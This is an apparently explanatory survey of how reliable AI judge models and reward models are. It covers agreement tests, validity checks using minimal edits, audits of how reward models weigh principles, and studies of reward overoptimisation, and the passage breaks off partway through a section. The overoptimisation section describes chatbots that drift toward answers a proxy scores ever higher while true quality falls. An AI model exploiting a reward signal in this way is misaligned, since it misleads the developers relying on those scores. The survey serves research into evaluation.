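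Suppose three pharmacists mark the same 100 answers. For each answer, the developer checks whether the judge's mark or the first pharmacist's mark is closer to the marks of the other two. They are equally close on 75 answers, the judge is closer on 10, and the pharmacist is closer on 15. If ties count for both, the judge does at least as well on 85 answers and the pharmacist on 90.

The judge is 5 points behind, but because it is much cheaper, the developer can choose a margin by which it may trail. With a margin of 20 points, a statistical test shows that the judge's true shortfall is very probably smaller than the margin, so the judge wins. The developer then repeats the comparison with the second pharmacist set aside, and again with the third, correcting for testing three times. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the pharmacists.

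The result can depend heavily on the margin. With a margin of 10 points instead of 20, the judge would not have won on the same marks. Statistics can't determine what the margin should be, because choosing it means deciding how much accuracy to give up for a lower cost.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four prompting methods on ten datasets. At least one combination passed on nine of the datasets, but this is a generous way to count because up to 24 combinations were tried on each. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the test to data in which different people have marked different items. It repeatedly draws a few human marks for each item, replaces one with the model's mark, and checks whether agreement within the group falls. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed in about half of the cases tried, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

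These tests set a clearer standard than "over 80%", and a developer can apply them before relying on a judge. But they measure how closely a judge agrees with the other raters. If all three pharmacists share an outdated belief about a drug, a judge that shares it will pass, and a better-informed judge may fail.

### Reliable but not valid

To measurement specialists, an instrument is reliable if its results are consistent and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilos too much is reliable but not valid. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that research on judge models has focused on reliability and left validity relatively unexplored.

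Judges sometimes fail even the reliability tests. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, both score answers from 1 to 5 and compare them in pairs. The scores and comparisons conflicted in 23% of cases. In 15% of the small groups of answers tested, the comparisons were inconsistent with each other. For instance, the judge might prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C.

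These figures partly reflect the coarse scale. If a judge gives two answers a 4 and then prefers one of them, Wang and colleagues count a conflict, although a teacher could do the same without being confused. When they asked for finer scores and took into account the probability the model assigned to each, conflicts fell to 15%. Using the judge's confidence to settle unclear comparisons reduced the second kind of inconsistency to about 4%. A developer can therefore remove much of the inconsistency without improving the judge's knowledge of warfarin.

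Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, tested for the opposite fault, choosing a winner between two identical answers. They call this dark current, after the signal that a light sensor gives in complete darkness. In their main study, two judges received 102 pairs of identical answers under neutral instructions and again under strict ones, and never chose a winner.

A judge that called every pair a tie would get the same perfect result, so the researchers also gave the judges pairs in which a benchmark marks one answer as better. Both judges passed this test under the neutral instructions, but under the strict ones neither met the requirement of a success rate reliably above 75%. An average can also hide a weakness. In a larger study, another judge passed overall on 485 items, but under the strict instructions it chose the marked answer in only 58 of the 154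 cases about following precise instructions.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how assessing a judge without any labels can go wrong when developers use KR-20, a statistic from educational testing. KR-20 measures whether answers that meet one item on a checklist tend to meet the others. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, checked short science answers against ten-item checklists, and KR-20 was nearly the same for its verdicts (0.5223) as for the correct ones (0.5231).

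A judge that never erred would also have had a KR-20 of 0.52, so that score isn't evidence that the judge was poor. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, changing only the mix of answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. The study used one judge and artificial answers, but Zhu's main point, that KR-20 can't separate the judge's errors from the properties of the answers when there is one judge and one set of instructions, follows from how the statistic works. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones was more informative. The judge wrongly accepted 10.4% of the missing items and wrongly rejected only 0.1% of those present, so a gate that used it would be too lenient.

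Agreement among several judge models is another possible substitute for human labels. In *ValueBlindBench*, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, score explanations of investment decisions. The models' weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.72 overall, above the 0.4 threshold set in advance. It was only 0.20 on whether an explanation took account of the portfolio's limits. The judges also scored short but correct explanations 2.81 points below ordinary ones on a five-point scale, which shows that judges can agree because they share a bias.

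### Edits that should and should not change a verdict

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of validity. It argues that a valid judge's verdict must stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and must change when a small edit changes that quality.

The test case is whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. One example is the sentence "In this trial, ibuprofen may have increased bleeding in older patients on warfarin." Moving "in this trial" to the end doesn't change the claim. Replacing "older patients" with "patients" makes it cover more people, and deleting "may have" makes it more certain. A judge that checks claims against evidence should ignore the first edit and react to the other two.

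Chen and colleagues report separate scores for the two conditions because averaging them would give two useless judges the same mark. A judge that gives everything the same verdict always meets the first condition and never the second, while one that changes its verdict after any edit always meets the second and never the first.

The researchers used one family of models to write the edits, a second to check them and a third to judge them, so that no model assessed its own work. Three people then independently decided whether each of 478 edits had made a claim go further. The researchers kept only the edits that most of these readers said had the intended effect, and dropped any type of edit on which the readers agreed too little. This left 246 edits that should change a verdict and 96 that shouldn't.

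The seven judges, none of them a flagship model, kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the edits that changed nothing relevant, but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that changed something relevant. The best judge on these relevant edits, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56% of them, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, after 9%. All seven changed their verdicts more often when an edit broadened a claim (38% on average) than when it made a claim more certain (26%). They did so only 21% of the time when an edit removed a cautious word such as "may".

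The 31.9% depends partly on the method. The judges gave grades, which the researchers converted into verdicts using a cut-off for each judge that kept at least 90% of verdicts unchanged after harmless edits. A looser cut-off would have caught more real changes but also caused more false reactions. A judge may also have noticed a change but moved its grade too little to affect the verdict. The study covers only exaggerated claims, so the figure may be quite different for drug safety, or for larger models.

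The study still shows how a judge can do well in ordinary tests without measuring the intended quality. Good and bad answers in those tests usually differ in many ways, and a judge may respond to any of them. The minimal edits remove most of the differences other than the one being tested.

### Labels that a scorer can match without reading

Chen and colleagues then examined the collections of human and benchmark labels that researchers use to test judges. They built a simple scorer that uses only surface features, such as letter patterns, punctuation and formatting, and gave it the same pairs of answers that a judge would see. It reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, compared with 50% for guessing. This range covers only four of the five collections mentioned in their abstract, because the fifth has no paired comparisons.

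The highest figure, 67.4%, was for the human votes in MT-Bench. This makes GPT-4's agreement of over 80% less impressive, since it should be compared with 67% rather than 50%, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 relied on surface features. The simple scorer had also learned from other labels in the same collection, which a general-purpose judge may never have seen. In the two cases where the researchers could fit a scorer to one collection and test it on another, it did much worse, so each collection seems to have its own patterns that predict the labels.

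The MT-Bench figure also has two possible explanations. The collection may contain accidental clues to the right answer, or people may really prefer certain lengths and layouts. If they do, a judge that favours them would be measuring human preference accurately, but not the accuracy of drug advice.

Removing such clues is difficult. RewardBench, a test for reward models, limited the length of preferred answers to keep longer answers from winning, but in the published set, always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench, which presents each pair in three levels of style, was the closest to chance, at 54.7%. Chen and colleagues recommend that design and ask researchers to report a surface-only scorer's result alongside any figure for a judge.

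### Judging without knowing the answer

A judge may also agree with people on easy questions and fail on those it can't answer itself. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions, each with answers from two weaker chatbots shown in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, it accepted a wrong answer as correct. It did so in 6 trials when it reasoned step by step first, and in 3 when it worked from a reference solution.

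GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to at least one problem that it could solve when asked separately, so ignorance wasn't the only cause of its grading errors. A current model would presumably do far better on ten problems of this kind, but every judge meets questions at the edge of its ability, where a confident wrong answer is likely to be hardest to detect. The reference solution helps because the judge can compare two texts instead of solving the problem, but somebody still has to know the right answer to supply it.

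A Polish experiment shows that a judge model may not mark reliably even when it has a reference answer. Applicants for membership of the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes about public contracts in Poland, have to write a judgment in a practice case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three models in the 2025 examination. The official committee marked the models' judgments out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. GPT-4o also marked them, using criteria from the committee's documents and the correct legal analysis of the case.

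| | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee's mark for legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o's mark for legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three judgments, whereas GPT-4o would have passed them all comfortably. GPT-4o rated the Claude judgment above GPT-4.1's and gave a similar mark to the text from Bielik, a small Polish model, which the committee considered unfit. The committee and GPT-4o were much closer on language, where the committee gave 7, 7 and 3 out of 10 and GPT-4o gave each judgment 8.

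The committee's comments explain much of the difference. The judgments cited provisions that didn't exist or didn't apply, and the reasoning contradicted itself. But GPT-4.1's text looked so professional that it impressed even the committee until they read it closely. GPT-4o's feedback mostly went no deeper than that first impression.

A sample of three texts and one older judge model is too small to show how often this happens. In the same project, GPT-4o was about 97% accurate at extracting formal details such as dates and fees from case files, so it wasn't generally incompetent in Polish procurement law. A developer who tested it on formal details or language and then trusted it with legal reasoning would have been badly misled.

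### Whether judges favour their own work

A company that uses its own model as the judge gets inflated results if the judge prefers answers from its own model family. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and for Claude-v1 the difference was 25%. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models were biased towards their own answers.

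It is hard to test whether a judge model is biased towards its own answers, because those answers may be better. A model that knows about warfarin, for example, will tend both to give sound advice about it and to recognise sound advice. To isolate the bias, researchers would have to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, and Zheng and colleagues saw no easy way to do this.

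In 2026, Zhu listed a preference for a model's own text among the documented faults of judges. Chang and colleagues found that when a single model ranked investment explanations, the ranking depended on which company's model was the judge. As a precaution, they left out each judge in turn and checked whether the ranking stayed the same. This is easier than proving favouritism, and it protects against any fault peculiar to one model family, but not against faults that all the judges share.

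### Four assumptions behind the practice

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that developers adopted judge models on four assumptions they hadn't properly examined: that the models can stand in for human judgment, evaluate capably, do so at scale, and save money. The case for trusting a judge's verdicts depends on the first two, and scale and savings matter only if those verdicts are worth having.

Studies usually support the first assumption by showing that a judge's scores correlate with human ones. Chehbouni and colleagues object that this shows little unless the human scores are valid. Their example is SummEval, a collection of summaries that people rated for qualities such as fluency. The original raters received a definition of fluency, saw five summaries at a time and used a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies gave judge models other definitions or none, showed them one or two summaries,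 and used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. If the human and model scores still correlate, it is unclear what they both measure.

The second assumption has a similar problem. Judge models often apply their own idea of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions, and they mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. Separate marks for each quality can therefore look more precise than they are. Chehbouni and colleagues make this argument in a position paper with selected examples, so it doesn't show how common these problems are. But the Polish marks are consistent with it, since GPT-4o gave texts high scores for legal provisions when their main merit was style.

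### When several ratings are reasonable

Comparing a judge's ratings with reference labels assumes that each item has one right label. Usami and colleagues cite work by Guerdan and others on "rating indeterminacy", which separates a judge's errors from cases where more than one rating is defensible.

Chen and colleagues came across such a case by accident. Some of their edits only added a short description, and they expected readers to judge the claim unchanged. In one batch of 46, two readers almost never thought that the edit made the claim go further, but the third thought so 32 times. The third reader agreed well with the others on the rest of the material, so carelessness wasn't the cause. The instructions didn't specify whether describing something more precisely changes what a sentence claims about it. The researchers excluded these edits instead of letting the majority decide.

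Most agreement studies treat the majority's label as correct. Suppose pharmacists have to decide whether answer A, which omits the warning signs of bleeding, is "complete enough", and they split 55 to 45 in favor of yes. A judge that answers yes is then scored as right, and one that answers no as wrong, even if many of the pharmacists think either verdict is reasonable.

A developer could instead ask each pharmacist to mark every verdict they would accept, and count the judge as wrong only when it gives one they reject. This would need clearer instructions and more of the pharmacists' time, but it would keep the developer from choosing between two judges effectively by chance. It would also show which parts of the standard are unsettled, so somebody could decide them openly.

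### The reply that people are noisy too

Defenders of judge models can answer much of this criticism by pointing to the problems with human evaluation. In MT-Bench, people disagreed with one another about as often as GPT-4 disagreed with them. Chehbouni and colleagues themselves describe decades of human evaluation with vague instructions and undefined criteria. Chang and colleagues say that a panel of experts is also a measuring instrument, and that researchers should test its agreement and stability too. Testing the panel matters most in fields such as investment, where the experts can't yet know who was right.

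Human labels are noisy, so judge models shouldn't be expected to agree with them perfectly. If a pharmacist is right about 90% of answers, even a perfect judge will agree with the pharmacist only 90% of the time. But a judge that copied all the pharmacist's mistakes would agree 100% of the time and look better than the perfect judge. Noise in human labels therefore weakens the evidence for judge models as well as the evidence against them.

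A majority vote among several people can be more accurate than a single judge model if the people's mistakes are independent. A judge model that is right 90% of the time is more accurate than one pharmacist who is right 80% of the time, but five such pharmacists voting together would be right about 94% of the time.

### What agreement cannot decide

Agreement can be good evidence for a judge in two of the roles that Coyne distinguishes. If designers want a judge to decide as they would, its agreement with them on new cases measures how well it does so. If they want facts, its agreement with experts is evidence to the extent that the experts are right.

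People can disagree about contested questions without either side being mistaken. Suppose 60% of a community would allow a chatbot to joke about religion and 40% wouldn't. Two people chosen at random would agree 52% of the time, while a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. By this measure, the judge represents the community better than the average member does, although it never gives the answer that 40% of them want. To address this, Calderon and colleagues propose a version of their test that respects minority opinions. Even a judge that passed it would only be predicting the community's views, as an opinion poll does.

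The Polish examination shows the difference between predicting a decision and having the power to make it. The committee's marks count because its members know procurement law, but also because Polish regulations set out how the state selects members of the Chamber. If a later model matched the committee's marks on a thousand judgments, the government would have a good reason to consider using it, and perhaps to change the regulations. Until the regulations changed, a candidate whom the model passed and the committee failed would still have failed.

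## Audits of reward models: how they decide when written principles do not

Written principles don't always determine which reply is better. Suppose a reward model scores two replies to the warfarin question. Answer A advises against ibuprofen and suggests paracetamol, while answer D only tells the user to ask a pharmacist. The principle "be as helpful as possible" favours A, and "don't act as if you are giving professional advice" favours D. The reward model will score one of them higher anyway. An agreement study can show whether people would have picked the same reply without showing which principle had more influence on the score.

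Researchers can learn how reward models decide when written principles do not settle the choice by examining many verdicts together. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) examines the verdicts of human annotators, reward models and chatbots in this way. It defines alignment discretion as the room an annotator has to decide which response is better, and counts any person or model that chooses between two responses as an annotator.

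### What annotators share with courts

The idea comes from the debate between Hart and Dworkin about how much freedom judges have. Dworkin held that a rule either applies to a case or doesn't, whereas principles have weight. A court can accept both free speech and privacy as principles and still let one outweigh the other in a particular case. Annotators have to weigh helpfulness against harm in the same way, often in situations that nobody considered when writing the principles.

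Buyl and colleagues also point out where the comparison with courts fails. Courts decide relatively few cases, and later courts can gradually correct a bad precedent. An annotator makes many small choices and records only which response they preferred. The reward model trained on those choices may weigh the principles differently from the annotators, and so may the chatbot. Any mistake can affect millions of conversations as soon as the company releases the chatbot. There are too many choices to review one at a time, so Buyl and colleagues measure patterns in them.

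### When principles agree, conflict or don't apply

In their method, an assessor compares each pair of responses on one principle at a time and decides which response follows it better, or that neither clearly does. The principles agree if at least one favours a response and none favours the other. They conflict if two favour different responses, and they are indifferent if none favours either.

In the warfarin example, "avoid harm" and "be helpful" both favour answer A over answer B, which recommends ibuprofen. The principles conflict over answers A and D. If two copies of answer A differed only in their greeting, no principle would favour either copy.

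In one example from the data, principles conflicted when a user asked how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. One response asked whether it would help to know how belief in God can be good for the friend, and the other asked how the user wanted to persuade them. The principles "balance both sides" and "avoid harm" favoured the first response, while "be helpful" and "be obedient" favoured the second. The human annotator and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the first, and DeepSeek-V3 chose the second.

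When the principles agree on which of two responses is better, an annotator who follows them has no choice to make. When they conflict, the annotator can justify the choice by citing one of them, but when none favors either response, nothing on the list explains the choice. Developers can't easily fix this by rewriting the list, because adding principles to cover more pairs of responses tends to create more conflicts, and narrowing principles to reduce conflicts leaves more pairs without guidance.

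### Three measures of discretion

Discretion arbitrariness is how often an annotator contradicts the principles when they agree on which response is better. Suppose the principles agree on 400 pairs where the annotator also has a preference, and the annotator prefers the response they disfavor in 88 of them. The arbitrariness is 88/400, or 22%. Choosing by coin toss would give about 50%.

Principle supremacy is how often an annotator sides with one principle over another when the two conflict. If "avoid harm" and "be helpful" conflict in 50 pairs and the annotator sides with "avoid harm" in 35, its supremacy over "be helpful" is 70%. Buyl and colleagues turn these rates into a ranking with the same formula that reward models use for answers. In this example, "avoid harm" would have a weight about 0.85 higher than "be helpful", because sigmoid(0.85) is about 0.70.

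Discretion discrepancy is the share of pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite order. A list of 21 principles contains 210 pairs, so two annotators who disagree about 42 pairs have a discrepancy of 20%. Identical rankings give 0%, reversed rankings 100%, and unrelated rankings about 50%.

### What the audit found

Buyl and colleagues used two datasets in which people had already chosen between paired responses, with 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF. Their 21 principles were the statements that opened the public vote in Collective Constitutional AI. GPT-4o judged each pair under each principle separately. The principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of pairs, and in the rest they either agreed or favored neither response.

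| Annotator | Arbitrariness, HH | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy with people, HH | Discrepancy with people, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward model built on Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model built on Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Most downloaded reward model for each dataset | 21.0% | 18.3% | 28.4% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 0.93% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
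| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |

On HH, all three reward models contradicted the principles less often than people did, even though the models had learned from people's choices. Careless rating could explain this. If raters carelessly pick the more harmful response in three pairs out of ten, a model fitted to thousands of their choices can still learn that they usually prefer the less harmful one.

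The two reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained also ranked the principles in much the same order as people did. When principles conflicted in the HH dataset, people gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom, and no principle took priority in every conflict.

The evidence is thin for treating the low rank of free speech as a failure to protect a fundamental right, as Buyl and colleagues do. Their free-speech principle tells the AI not to censor "even when confronted with potentially harmful or offensive content". This part of HH is about avoiding harm, so annotators who preferred the less harmful response would often have had to go against that principle.

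### GPT-4o as the yardstick

GPT-4o's arbitrariness of 0.65% compares its overall preferences with its own readings of the principles, because GPT-4o also decided what each principle required, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. The low figure therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4o followed the principles almost perfectly. Everyone else's figures also depend on GPT-4o's readings. A person who thinks a blunt refusal would hurt a distressed user may be following "avoid harm" faithfully and still contradict GPT-4o's reading of it.

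The definition of agreement adds to the problem because one principle is enough to establish it. If GPT-4o finds 20 principles irrelevant but thinks one response sounds slightly too much like a human, the principles count as agreeing on the other response, and an annotator who prefers the first because it is better written counts as arbitrary.

The chatbots could also answer that neither response was clearly better, an option the human data lacks, and Buyl and colleagues left those pairs out of the chatbots' figures. If the annotator in the 400-pair example could skip 100 hard pairs, including 58 of the 88 contradictions, arbitrariness would fall from 22% to 10% without any change in the annotator's values.

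A more basic objection is that nobody had asked these annotators to apply the 21 principles. Anthropic had largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about harm, and Buyl and colleagues asked the chatbots only which response was better. Hart's scorer can make mistakes because the scoring rule binds the scorer, but the annotators weren't bound by these principles. The principles also conflict, since one puts the common good above individual preferences and another puts individual liberty above collective welfare. That makes sense for statements that people are about to vote on, but it makes the principles inconsistent as instructions.

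The 28.9% is therefore the rate at which people's choices departed from a standard that researchers chose later, as one model, GPT-4o, interpreted it. "Arbitrary" is too strong a word for that. The comparison between people and reward models is more reliable because GPT-4o's interpretations were the same for both, and it suggests that reward models learn much of how their raters weigh principles.

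### From reward model to chatbot

Buyl and colleagues then used their reward models to train two chatbots, based on Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. If the chatbots had learned people's ranking of the principles, the discrepancy between them and people should have fallen. On HH it rose slightly, from 69.0% to 71.2% for Llama and from 39.1% to 43.9% for Mistral. It also rose for both chatbots on PKU. All the changes were within the margin of error, so the experiment gave no sign that the chatbots had learned the ranking.

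This evidence is weaker than it seems because training rewarded the chatbots for writing good responses, while the test had them choose between two existing ones. A chatbot might learn to write harmless replies without getting better at recognising them. The small models may also have misunderstood the question. Even before this training, Llama contradicted principles that agreed with each other on 66% of the HH pairs, which is worse than chance. Mistral did so on 8% of the HH pairs and 59% of the PKU pairs.

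Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, explains why tests on fixed responses can miss a lot. A chatbot that receives an unclear request can ask a question, refuse, or give a cautious answer, and each is a way of applying its principles. An auditor who offers it two ready-made responses never sees which of these it would have chosen. Razeghi argues that the possible error is at most the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the chatbot and the test set give to any group of responses. If that distance is 0.3, an audit that finds failures in 5% of cases can't rule out a failure rate of 35% in use.

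### What one reward model learned from its data

An auditor can also look for the features of a text that raise its score, without starting from a list of principles. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) did this with an open-source reward model from OpenAssistant, apparently the one that Buyl and colleagues tested as the most downloaded for HH. It compared a version trained on other data with a later version also trained on Anthropic's 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features, and a regression estimated how many points each feature added to the score with the others held constant.

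Training on the preference data led the reward model to score harmless text above harmful text, as intended, but only reduced its bonus for eloquence. Harmless text scored 0.85 points below harmful text in the earlier version and 2.09 points above it in the later one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a harmless response would beat an otherwise similar harmful one about 30 times in 100 before this training and 89 times after it. The eloquence bonus fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points, but an eloquent response would still beat an equally harmless and helpful plain one about 69 times in 100.

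In 26% of pairs, the later version still gave the higher score to the response people had rejected, even though it had trained on those pairs. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier version had agreed with people and the later one didn't. Revel and colleagues also had a small model reword 1% of the pairs to change their tone but not their meaning, and the reward model's agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new disagreement rose by 13% when the rewording made the preferred response less positive.

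When the reward model disagreed with people, GPT-4 Turbo often did too. It agreed with people on 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model agreed with them, but on 34% of the pairs where both versions disagreed, excluding pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo found no difference. People may have mislabelled the second group, or the two models may share a bias. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs, so many of the human labels could be close to guesses. But Revel and colleagues warn that using language models to assess alignment can become circular. Mislabelling or a shared bias could also explain why some reward models contradicted GPT-4o's readings less often than people did.

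### Values that come with the base model

A measure that doesn't come from another model avoids this circularity. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used lists of words that human experts had sorted by the values the words express. Words such as "success" and "skills" express agency, the pursuit of one's own goals, and words such as "love" and "friends" express communion, the forming of relationships. The study examined whether a reward model keeps the values of its base model, the language model from which developers built it.

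Researchers asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every item in its vocabulary as the reply. They used 54 versions of the question, half of which asked about the worst thing. On the positive questions, reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On average, the ten top-scoring replies included 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models. In an earlier study, the same group estimated that the base model accounted for about 27% of the variation in how much reward models' word rankings differed from one another.

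This comparison can't show that the base model caused the difference, because the ten reward models also learned from different preference data. So Christian and colleagues built their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. When they trained on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. With a larger collection, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to close most of the gap. A reward model built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. For comparison, Buyl and colleagues trained their reward models on about 44,000 pairs from HH and 74,000 from PKU.

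The difference already existed before any preference training. The exact solution to the training objective can be rearranged to give the reward for an answer, which is β times the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability for it and the original model's, plus a constant. Christian and colleagues therefore treated Llama as if it were a trained version of Gemma and calculated which replies such training would have rewarded, giving more weight to replies the models were likely to produce. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

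These results are good evidence that two reward models trained on the same human choices can still favour different values. They don't show how much this matters for ordinary answers, because most of the tests used one-word replies to very broad questions and the controlled training used models with only 2 or 3 billion parameters. A preference for "Freedom" over "Love" may not affect how a reward model scores advice about warfarin. It could matter more when a user asks whether to take a job far from an elderly parent, because either answer can be reasonable and a small leaning might decide which one scores higher.

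### How much the wording decides

Changing the judge while keeping the principle the same gives a more direct estimate of the judge's influence. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had six models draw up principles from three collections of human preferences and apply them to pairs of responses. When two different models considered a principle relevant, they favoured the same response about 72% to 73% of the time. A single model favoured the same response on repeated runs about 81% of the time, so changing the judge added about 8 points of disagreement to the roughly 19% found with the same judge.

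A judge also has to combine the principles. Suppose "be concise" and "be friendly" favour answer D, and "warn about serious risks" favours answer A. A majority vote of the principles would choose D, but a sensible judge would probably let the warning about bleeding outweigh the other two. Clifford and colleagues found that a language model and a majority vote reached the same verdict from the same principles 73% of the time. The language model matched people's choices more often (64.5% against 60.7%), perhaps because it weighed the principles in its own way, which nobody had written down.

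Better wording reduced this influence. After the researchers filtered out weak principles and rewrote vague ones, the language model and the majority vote agreed 78% of the time, and their accuracy was almost the same (65.5% and 64.6%). The rewriting barely improved agreement between different models on individual principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a similar difficulty with 56 rules and five judge models. Whether a model read a rule narrowly, by its wording, or broadly, by its purpose, depended on both the model and the rule.

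Much more detailed instructions may achieve more. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that a separate, structured set of definitions for each category reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57 when they sorted conversations into those categories. That task requires less weighing than choosing the better of two answers. The models also followed the written text more faithfully than human annotators did. Most of the remaining disagreements involved ambiguous cases to which more than one provision applied.

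How much the judge has to decide therefore depends on the standard, and precise definitions can leave it little. When the standard is a list of broad principles, the judge has to settle every pair on which they conflict, which is 15% to 20% of pairs by GPT-4o's reading, and every pair on which they favor neither response. How the judge interprets a single principle can also change the result.

Even when judges agree, the wording of the principles may not be the reason, because models with similar training might agree without it. GPT-4o gave its overall preferences without seeing the principles, yet when it read the principles as agreeing with one another, its preferences matched them more than 99% of the time. A developer can test whether the wording matters by changing the standard and keeping the answers the same. If the judge prefers answer A to the shorter answer D both when told to choose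 the fullest answer and when told to choose the briefest, the verdict comes from the judge rather than the instruction.

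## Training experiments: what happens when verdicts become rewards

Training a model on a judge's verdicts produces new answers, including kinds that nobody thought of when testing the judge, whereas a test that varies the judge's instruction uses existing answers. The judge's scores may stop tracking quality on these new answers. Even if the scores still track quality, the model may learn something other than what the developer meant to reward.

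### The overoptimisation curve

Measuring how quality changes during training takes more human labels than most researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot's answers for a high proxy score and scored the results with the gold model.

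The simplest way to do this is best-of-n sampling, in which a chatbot writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The selected answers differ from the chatbot's usual ones by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for the best of 16 and about 10 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues measured distance as d, the square root of this divergence, and found that the gold score follows the formula

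gold score = d(a − bd).

A score of 0 is the original chatbot's average, and a and b depend on the proxy. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gold score is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 at d = 5. It falls back to 1.6 at d = 8 and to 0 at d = 10. Beyond that, the selected answers are worse than unselected ones. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who sees only that score would think the answers were still improving.

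These values put the peak at the best of about 200 billion answers. The experiments went up to 60,000 answers and showed the same rise and fall at much smaller distances. Gao and colleagues had proposed the formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers, so the larger samples tested whether it held beyond that range. For reinforcement learning, the formula becomes d(a − b log d), which falls more gently, with the gold score returning to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, compared with twice the distance for best-of-n.

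Larger proxies and more labels both led to better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data. A developer therefore can't use the curve to calculate how many more labels would make a longer training run safe.

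The usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model, did no more than stopping training early would. At any given distance from the original model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Simple random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 1. Answers that score 5 points above the mean are then 4 points better on average, and those that score 10 points above it are 8 points better. Selection would improve answers by less than the scores indicate, but it would never make them worse on average. The proxies must have had some other kind of error, which supports the doubt that Kwa and colleagues raised about treating error as independent of quality.

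Direct alignment methods train a chatbot directly on choices between answers, without a reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also describes these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the rise and fall.

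All these curves use a gold model's scores as the measure of true quality. They show how far a proxy can lead a chatbot away from answers the gold model scores highly, but not whether those answers are good.

### A gold-standard judge that approved bad answers

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the same design in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* to compare two kinds of judge model, and they also read the answers. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 scored examples.

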